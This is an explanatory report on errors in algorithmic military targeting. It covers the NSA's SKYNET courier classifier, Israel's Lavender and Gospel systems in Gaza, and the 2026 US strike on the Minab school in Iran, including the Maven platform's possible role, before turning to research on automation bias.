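The best version used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a phone, such as whether it connected to more than a certain number of towers. The phone's score is, in effect, the trees' vote on whether it looks like a courier's. Analysts choose a cut-off score, and a stricter one produces fewer false alarms but misses more couriers. The NSA reported the false-alarm rate at the cut-off where the program missed half of the known couriers. The last column of this table multiplies that rate by 55 million.

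| Method | False-alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average known courier | 20 per cent | 11 million |
| Random forest trained on known couriers | 0.18 per cent | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra phones from intelligence reports | 0.008 per cent | 4,400 |

The 55 million "selectors" are phone or SIM identities, not people, although Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, which also calculates 99,000 false alarms, calls them users. One person may have several SIM cards, and a family may share a phone, so the number of innocent people affected could be lower or higher than the table suggests.

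Even at the lowest false alarm rate, real couriers' phones would be a small minority of those flagged, for the same reason that most Patriot alarms could be false even if the classifier was nearly always right. The rate is also uncertain because the NSA measured it on 100,000 phones, where 0.008 per cent is only eight false alarms. By chance alone, the true number across 55 million phones could easily be half or twice the estimated 4,400.

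#### How good was the test?

Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test such a model. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes him as saying that the results would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing. The slides partly address this objection by showing that analysts removed one courier at a time, trained the program on the remaining six and checked whether it could find the one they had removed. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian also disputed the press accounts of the program.

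Ball's point about numbers still holds, because with seven couriers, a measured miss rate of about half is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from roughly 10 to 90 per cent. Another slide shows that the known al-Qaeda phones mostly clustered together, apart from the general population. If the seven men worked in similar ways, it would be fairly easy to find one from the habits of the other six, and the test would reveal little about couriers who behaved differently.

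The NSA also checked its scores against phones it already had under surveillance. Of the 100 phones with the highest scores, six were already being monitored, 46 times as many as a random choice would have produced. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The result shows that the program was finding phones that interested the agency, but not that the agency's interest was justified. If a mistaken suspicion had put a phone under surveillance, a high score for that phone would still have counted as a success.

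The slides contain a possible example. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera. The same slide listed his employer and a number from the American government's database of suspected terrorists. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his work required him to travel where militants were active and to call people who knew them. He denies any association with al-Qaeda. If that is true, the computer may still have measured his behaviour correctly, because a reporter who covers al-Qaeda and a courier who works for it can leave much the same phone records.

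#### No proof that it chose targets

No public evidence shows that anyone died because of a SKYNET score. The slides describe an experiment in finding couriers and do not mention strikes. A courier can also be more useful alive, since he may lead to the people whose messages he carries. Popular Science pointed out that nobody outside the agency knew whether the NSA had later improved the program or abandoned it.

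In 2014 the Afghanistan Analysts Network highlighted a report that the NSA was using electronic surveillance as the main way to locate people for drone strikes. The network cited Takhar as a case in which that method had killed the wrong man. This gave grounds to suspect that patterns were also used to identify strangers as suspects, but did not prove this, because locating a known suspect's phone is a different task.

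Zaidan sued the American government in 2017, alleging that he was on a list of people it might kill because SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist (*Zaidan v. Trump*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed his claim in 2018. Courthouse News quotes her as calling the alleged link "mere speculation presented as a fact". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* explains that he had not given enough facts to support an inference that his name was on the list. Collyer ruled on what he could show without access to secret records, so her decision does not establish what the government did with SKYNET's scores.

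## What is known about errors in Israel's target lists in Gaza?

Israeli intelligence officers say their army used a score much like SKYNET's to decide whom to bomb in Gaza. The war there began after Hamas, the Islamist movement that ran the territory, led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed around 1,200 people. The officers said one in ten people on the target lists was there by mistake. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that any machine identifies militants.

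Most of the officers' claims come from two investigations by +972 Magazine, run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The second, which the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces, drew on six officers who had served in the war. The sources for both spoke anonymously.

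### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings as possible targets. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) describes it as a tool that combines data from many sources and suggests which sites an analyst should study. According to +972's sources, the proposed buildings include the homes of suspected militants.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, said that the machine produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza, compared with the 50 a year the army had once produced. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates this as an increase of 72,900 per cent. That calculation assumes the machine could sustain its pace from an 11-day operation for a full year, and the figure refers to nominations, not strikes. A source from the army's target unit told +972 Magazine that staff worked from a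 checklist and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

Lavender scores people as suspected militants, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts an officer when a marked person comes home. In its explanation, the IDF describes the Gospel and Lavender but does not mention "Where's Daddy?", so the public description of that system depends on the officers' accounts.

### From a score to a strike

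According to the officers, engineers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned what these people had in common and looked for the same features in most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.

The features the machine actually uses are secret. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of what such a machine could use. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months, which civilians in a war zone also do.

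In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, the training data contain known militants and many people whose status is unknown. Without confirmed civilians in the data, developers cannot directly count how often the software wrongly flags one, so they have to check a sample of its results by hand.

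Suppose a teacher in Gaza buys a phone that once belonged to a Hamas fighter, and the phone's history raises his Lavender score to 80. Lavender marks him if officers have set the threshold at 75, but not if they have set it at 85. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold".

Next, an officer confirms that the marked person is a man, usually from his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The teacher passes this check, so the software "Where's Daddy?" tracks him and sends an alert when he reaches his house. Other software estimates how many civilians are inside, and if the number is within the current limit, the house can be passed to the air force as a target. Three officers said that aircraft used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save the more expensive guided ones.

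No step after the first checks whether the teacher is a militant. A check for a male voice cannot detect that a militant has given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, which B. said caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

According to the April article, which Green Social Thought reposted, the software's estimate of civilian harm could undercount the people in houses whose residents had stayed. It took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half the families in 100 ten-person houses leave, fifty houses are empty and fifty still hold ten people, but the software estimates five in every house. With a limit of five, which B. said applied for a time, all 100 would qualify for a strike. An alert that the suspect is at home also makes it more likely that the house is one of the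 occupied ones.

A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, describes a different method, counting people from drone footage and from phones connecting to cell towers. The IDF may have used both methods.

### The officers and the IDF

The two sides contradict each other on almost every step.

| Question | Officers' account | IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores people and marks suspected militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
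| What does a mark mean? | Staff had to treat it much like an order | It can never be the only basis for a target |
| Who checks it? | An officer, for about 20 seconds, to confirm that the target is male | An analyst examines the intelligence independently, and an authorised officer approves |
| How many civilian deaths are acceptable? | In the first weeks, up to 15 or 20 for any junior militant | Staff assess each strike separately |

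The figure of 20 seconds per target comes only from B., who said he handled dozens of targets a day this way and had "zero added value as a human". But the article cites its sources in general for the wider claim that the only check on junior suspects was whether they were male or female.

The two accounts may differ partly because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be true if commanders let staff skip the procedures in the first weeks of the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

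Accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile. The IDF told The Guardian in April 2024 that it had no artificial intelligence system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, however, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. He does not name Lavender in the reported passages. The lecture seriously weakens the IDF's denial, but it does not show how carefully officers checked such predictions after October 2023.

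The officers' testimony is detailed, and some of it came from people who were not critics of the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind the investigation, has said some of the people he interviews "don't see what's wrong with what they did", according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

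The sources' accounts are not fully consistent. Several officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists automatically. Another, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. If both are right, automatic approval had little time to affect these strikes. But one source said the tracking list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, which suggests a longer period. The Guardian's coverage does not help settle this because +972 had shared the same accounts with it (Fortune, 2024).

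### What the 10 per cent measured

The error rate reportedly came from an internal test. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and they judged it right about 90 per cent of them. If the sample was 300 people, chance alone gives a margin of error of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{300}} \approx 0.034$$

so the true error rate at that time could easily have been anywhere from 7 to 13 per cent.

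The definition of a militant matters more. The April article first reports that the test measured "affiliation with Hamas", and later that 10 per cent of the people marked did not belong to its military wing. These are different standards, because Hamas also employed police officers and civil servants. If the staff counted 270 of 300 people as correct, but 60 of those 270 were police officers with no military role, the stricter standard would raise the number of errors from 30 to 90, or from 10 to 30 per cent.

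Lavender may have been trained on too loose a definition of a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on such examples will tend to mark similar people, and a reviewer who uses the same loose definition will count the results as correct.

The error rate would also have changed with the threshold. For example, if a strict threshold marked 20,000 people with a 10 per cent error rate, and a looser one added 17,000 people with lower scores, 30 per cent of them wrongly, the list would have 37,000 names and 7,100 errors, a rate of 19 per cent. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed all the time. None of the accounts gives the threshold that the staff used for their test.

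Israel's estimate of Hamas's size, about 30,000 members according to the November article, provides a rough check on the 90 per cent accuracy figure. If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 90 per cent were militants, it found 33,300 militants, more than the estimated membership of Hamas. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but only if Lavender missed very few people in either group. It is at least as likely that the definition of a militant was broad when the list was longest, or that the error rate by then was above 10 per cent.

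### What the error rate implies about deaths

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people marked by mistake, but they were not necessarily all killed. The IDF announced that it had attacked 15,000 targets in total in the first 35 days, including tunnels, rocket launchers and high-rise buildings. Most of the 37,000 cannot have been struck by then unless marked people often shared a house. There is no published figure for how many of them were struck later, or how many died.

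The share of errors among the people struck could also differ from the share on the list. A Hamas fighter may spend the war in a tunnel, while a civilian has no reason to think that anyone is looking for him. If a correctly marked man has a 20 per cent chance of being found at home and a wrongly marked one has a 60 per cent chance, the share of strikes that hit the wrong man is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.25$$

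or one in four, from a list that is 90 per cent accurate. The chances are invented, but the tracking of people to their homes makes an effect in this direction plausible.

Even so, misidentification may explain only a small part of the civilian deaths. Suppose that 1,000 strikes each kill the marked man and five civilians, and that 100 of the marked men are in fact civilians. The strikes would kill 5,100 civilians. A perfect list would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 600 civilians. The other 4,500 would still die in strikes on men whom Lavender had identified correctly, because of the decisions to attack junior militants at home and to accept so many civilian deaths for each one. A person could make both decisions without any software.

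The error rate also leaves out strikes on the right man's house when he was elsewhere. One officer said his team had a target at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved out with his family, and two other families with children were inside. Amnesty International found a similar case in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan district, where a strike on 10 October 2023 killed 40 people. A Hamas member lived in the building but was out. Nobody has shown that any of the three systems proposed that target.

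In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after such a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. The officers said the army dropped this battle damage assessment for junior suspects to save time, and the air force reported only whether the building had blown up. If so, the army had no routine way to check whether the 10 per cent figure was still correct.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

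The largest new body of testimony comes from *NAZA*, a documentary that Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor showed at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. *Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation* (Danan, 2026) reports that it includes interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The film adds witnesses but is not an independent investigation, because Abraham also reported the Lavender story. In a statement quoted in Outlook India's *NAZA Trailer*, the directors say that many of the film's revelations had already appeared in The Guardian, +972 and Local Call.

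Jewish News' *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes anger in Israel* reports that the IDF's spokesman, Effie Defrin, called the claims in the film's promotional material inaccurate and asked to see the whole film so that the army could answer each one. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film a "blood libel". Free Press Journal's *NAZA Documentary Backlash* adds that the army was considering legal action over the film and its sources, which gives other officers a strong reason to stay anonymous or silent. In its written explanation, updated in October 2026, the IDF still maintains that neither the Gospel nor Lavender selects targets.

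Two former senior officers told The Washington Post that an internal audit had found language software misreading Arabic slang. According to one former senior official, reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI. A commander reading such a report could not have known which findings needed a closer look. The published account does not connect the audit to Lavender, so it cannot be used to confirm or correct the 10 per cent figure.

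Public information on official inquiries is thin and partisan. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, a Turkish state broadcaster's article whose headline calls the Israeli army genocidal, summarises a later +972 investigation. It reports that the army had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, after tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had stood trial. It does not state how many of those cases involved Lavender or what the examiners found. It also relays the claim that whenever a strike killed someone the software had marked, the army recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, an error count based on those records would be close to zero.

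Outsiders cannot verify Lavender's inputs, its thresholds, the sample behind the 10 per cent, how many marked people the army attacked, or how long officers spent on each name. The IDF could clear up much of this by releasing the test results with the definition its staff used, and any computer logs that show when an officer opened and approved each target.

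## What caused the strike on the Minab school in 2026?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The American target database still listed the building as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, although it had been a school for about a decade.

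The evidence suggests that the main causes were an old record that several people had a chance to correct and a review that commanders rushed. Some American staff also seem to have trusted Maven, the targeting platform used to prepare the opening strikes, to catch this kind of error. Because Maven includes a language model, many people at first suspected that AI had picked the school. Most of the inside account comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

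### The morning of the strike

*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives the fullest account of the day. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

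One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes after leaving, he heard the explosions. He went back and found two burned bodies that he believed were theirs.

The attack hit at least five buildings in and around the base. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. The AP could not verify the number of missiles. Nothing suggests the missiles went astray. According to Military Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence.

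Counts of the dead differ, and reporters even give the Iranian state media figure differently. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives that figure as 168 children and 14 adults, while the AP gives it as 168 people in all. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, from Straight Arrow News, gives Amnesty International's count. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, spent months identifying the victims from public sources.

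| Whose figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, according to the AP | 168 | Not stated |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 identified |

Airwars' count is the most reliable because it has names for 157 of the dead: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults. The adults included 26 school staff and five parents, each of whom also lost at least one child. If Airwars is right that at most 168 people died, no more than 134 of them were children, so 168 was probably the total rather than the number of children.

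Some uncertainty will remain because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and families feared punishment for speaking to outsiders. The government also used the deaths for propaganda, as Amnesty International noted, and had published no list of names by the time of the AP's report.

### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Military Times reports that the school was less than 100 yards from the base, and cites a Reuters finding that the school had a website and was active on social media.

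The school kept a connection to the Revolutionary Guard, but this did not make the building a military target. It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base, and others came from the local Baluch minority.

At least one American analyst noticed the change. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg article, reports that the analyst was examining possible targets in Iran in 2019 and wrote remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

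Accounts differ on how clear the analyst's note was. Bloomberg's sources described remarks about changes at the site, while an American official told the AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. Identifying it as a school should have been enough to put the building on the no-strike list, whereas a note about a new wall would have called for more investigation. It is also unclear from the reports whether the later reviewers could see the note.

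The no-strike list did not protect the school either. Wes Bryant, who began working at the Pentagon's civilian protection office in 2024, told the AP that people there knew the list was out of date. He said staff cuts then stopped the office's work on updating it.

### The old database and its late replacement

The old label remained in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. A new wall in Minab is therefore recorded only if someone sees it, understands what it means and types in the correction.

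These weaknesses were known long before the strike. During the fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

MIDB's planned replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), should automate much of the work but is years behind schedule. Straight Arrow News reports that the outdated intelligence on Iranian targets came from both MIDB and MARS, so the new system seems to have been partly in use by February. If MARS held old entries copied from MIDB, automation would have made them easier to find but no more accurate.

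Connecting the analyst's tool to MIDB would have helped only with a rule for handling contradictions. If MIDB described a site as a naval building and the other tool had a newer note about a playground, the software could replace the old entry, display both, or block the target until someone resolved the conflict. Blocking gives the most protection but creates the most work for the analysts, who had already fallen behind.

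It isn't clear how old the information on Minab was. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, cites a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes, including the data on the base, was more than ten years old. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. Both could be true if someone had added newer imagery to an older record.

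The difference matters because a picture from 2019 should already have shown the wall, the entrance and the playground. If reviewers had such a picture, they needed to look at it and ask whether the building was still military, which didn't require a newer one.

### The last review

The school was a deliberate target, meaning one planned in advance, so staff had time to examine it before the war. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) describes the usual procedure. Military lawyers examine CENTCOM's list of targets, which has been compiled over decades, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, the reviewers can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this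 in Minab.

The plan for the first day left little opportunity to recheck targets. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on CENTCOM's list. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings, staff had only days to assess these targets because negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war.

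In July three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had warned senior commanders about old intelligence on Iranian sites. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* quotes the message that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". The commanders approved them anyway. Two of the three sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

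Before the war, analysts had updated some records, starting with mobile targets and those that posed the greatest threat. They left fixed sites, such as the one in Minab, until last, and many went unchecked. This order made sense for hitting enemy weapons such as missile launchers, which can move within a day, but it was less suited to protecting civilians, because a building's use can change while its location stays the same.

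A calculation with invented figures gives an idea of what rechecking might have cost. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets carry a warning, that each takes an analyst two hours to recheck, and that 50 analysts are available. Each analyst then needs

$$\frac{600 \times 2}{50} = 24 \text{ hours}$$

or two 12-hour shifts. The true figures may have been much worse. But commanders could also have begun with the 400 targets that carried no warning and left the others for later in the week. The United States chose when to start this war and which buildings to hit first.

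American doctrine also included target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Nobody has publicly established whether CENTCOM requested it. According to The Decoder, one former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team, which had by then been cut from ten people to one, did not review the site.

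People including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target at several stages. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. As with the embassy in Belgrade, the reviews appear to have relied on the same wrong record.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage with computer vision. The software company Palantir later developed it into the Maven Smart System, which covers much more of the kill chain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) draws on a description by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

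Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. Stanley said commanders previously needed eight or nine separate systems. When a user selects a target, the software identifies the unit in the best position to attack it and suggests weapons and a route. The user then chooses among the options and sends the plan onward.

The building struck in Minab was already on file, so computer vision did not have to discover it. The site was entered into Maven under its old label, along with other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes, a gain in speed that the military had already sought in exercises.

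### Did Claude rank the targets?

Claude is a language model made by Anthropic. Klare says it was added to Maven in late 2024. It had already drawn attention before the school strike because of reports that American forces had used it in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and because of a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. That attention helps explain why people suspected it so quickly after the strike.

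Journalists have described its job in quite different ways:

- Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents and passes the results to Maven.
- Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to produce lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance.
- Military Times attributes the ranking to Claude itself, and adds that it drafts legal justifications for strikes.
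- The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.
- heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets.

Some of this disagreement may come from loose wording. Maven can suggest and rank targets, as Albergotti also reports, and Klare does not specify which part of the combined system ranks them. A journalist could easily shorten "Maven, which contains Claude, ranks targets" to "Claude ranks targets". The figure of 1,000 is also doubtful. It matches the number of targets that American forces hit that day, whereas Military Times, citing The Washington Post, says the software generated "hundreds" of coordinates.

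None of these accounts describes what Claude did with the Minab record, if it did anything. If Claude ranked the site, it would have ranked it as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, which would deserve a high place in a plan to disable the Guard's navy. Ranking would not have tested whether that description was true. A summary could also have done harm if it left out the age of the intelligence, but nobody has reported that this happened.

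Some coverage of the strike has cited older accuracy figures for Maven. Military Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to Maven in 2026 because they predate the addition of Claude and measure how well the software recognised objects. They do not measure whether it could spot an outdated database entry.

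### Human error, ignored warnings and overreliance

In an article published on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti blamed people rather than AI. Former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told him that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter it in the database. Officials had already told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology.

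Later reporting has largely supported this account of the old record. Albergotti also argued that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. His point about what AI could do is fair, but the military already had AI in its targeting platform, and it did not prevent the strike. His sources described how the record went wrong, and could not rule out that staff then relied too heavily on the software.

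CNN's July report moved part of the blame from analysts to senior commanders. If its sources are right, the commanders knew many records were old and accepted the risk. That would make the strike less of an oversight than the March account suggests, even if nobody knew this building was a school.

Bloomberg's September investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried, has the best-placed sources, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They described many smaller failures, including overreliance on the AI in Maven, rather than one decisive mistake. Some CENTCOM staff expected the AI to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If nothing on the screen looked wrong, they may have assumed that someone or some system had already checked the intelligence.

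CNN's sources said that the system did produce warnings, which is hard to reconcile with what Bloomberg's sources said, that staff were waiting for Maven to produce them. A fault in how the systems were connected may have kept the alerts in the target-development platform and out of Maven, so that people at later stages never saw them. Alternatively, Maven may have displayed the alerts, and senior commanders who had been properly warned may have overridden them. The published reports do not settle which happened.

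Palantir denies that Maven was at fault. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that Palantir was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence against its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contract.

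The denial is plausible, since Maven may have done exactly what the contract required. But after the strike Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. One person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the staff were expecting a check the software could have offered, though it doesn't prove that Palantir had a duty to provide one earlier.

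Without Maven, the building would still have been mislabeled in the database, and planners might have bombed it anyway. Maven most likely contributed indirectly, by helping a limited staff prepare a very large attack quickly. Some of the staff thought it was also checking the records.

### The investigation

The published findings cover the strike and its legality better than the decisions that led to it. In September 2026 the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Amnesty International had already called the strike unlawful.

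The 2019 note, the ignored warnings and the overreliance on Maven are known only from leaks. Bloomberg, CNN and the AP each relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may have been the same people. Officials from one agency may have had reasons to blame another. The reports agree closely that the record was outdated, and the satellite images support this. There is no similar outside evidence to check the claims about what commanders saw and why they went ahead.

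The first two stages of the military's battle damage assessment took less than a week and indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, a full review of the intelligence that the DIA normally carries out after a noteworthy strike.

One of Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon was "in damage control". In 2025 a similar DIA review had contradicted President Trump's claims about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. An American official gave Cohen a different reason, saying that a separate, independent investigation had replaced the third stage and the two could not run at the same time. The first source disputed this. Sources said that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the investigation's interviews, while American forces were still bombing Iran and could have used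 the lessons.

That investigation began in March. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, assigned it to an Air Force general from outside his command, who submitted a report in April. CENTCOM then kept the report for further review. The official who spoke to Cohen said the failures went back years and needed more examination. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike in less than a month.

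The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab strike. Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had done it. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested, without evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article from October, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report on the strike until after the congressional elections at the earliest. The Democrats won control of Congress in those elections on 3 November. They have promised to investigate Hegseth's running of the Pentagon, according to The Straits Times' *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war*.

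The Minab report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The Army report that the AP obtained on 2 December was about another attack in the war, the Iranian drone strike in Kuwait that killed six American soldiers (The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*, 2026).

A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. But the House bill's 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon described the investigation as ongoing, as it still did in October, six months after the general submitted his report.

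## Can human reviewers catch errors when targeting speeds up?

Human reviewers can catch errors at speed, mostly when they can see evidence that a target is wrong and have some reason to doubt the machine. In Minab the target record was wrong, and some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Researchers have often studied how people use automated advice, but seldom with soldiers. The other evidence comes from one officer's comparison of shifts in 2003 and from a series of American exercises with Maven.

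### Acting on bad advice and missing what goes unflagged

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. The Patriot crew made an error of commission when they shot down the Tornado because their computer had labelled it a missile. If staff approved the Minab target because Maven showed no warning, they made an error of omission.

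People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example. The crew did ignore correct altitude readings for Flight 655, but the paper is wrong to say that they rejected a correct identification of the plane as an airliner by Aegis.

The engineer Mary Cummings came across automation bias while working on the controls for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile. She mapped the steps in an operator's decisions to see which a computer could take over and which it should not. Tests of a rough prototype decision aid "revealed the potential for automation bias". This result was a useful warning to designers, but it does not show how often operators would make such errors in service.

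Cummings also studied the effect of speed. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues set up a task in which a strike planner matched missiles to missions with a computer's help, and the time requirements changed towards the end. They hypothesised that people under time pressure rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. A much larger experiment has since given this idea some support.

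### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with either 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

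In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

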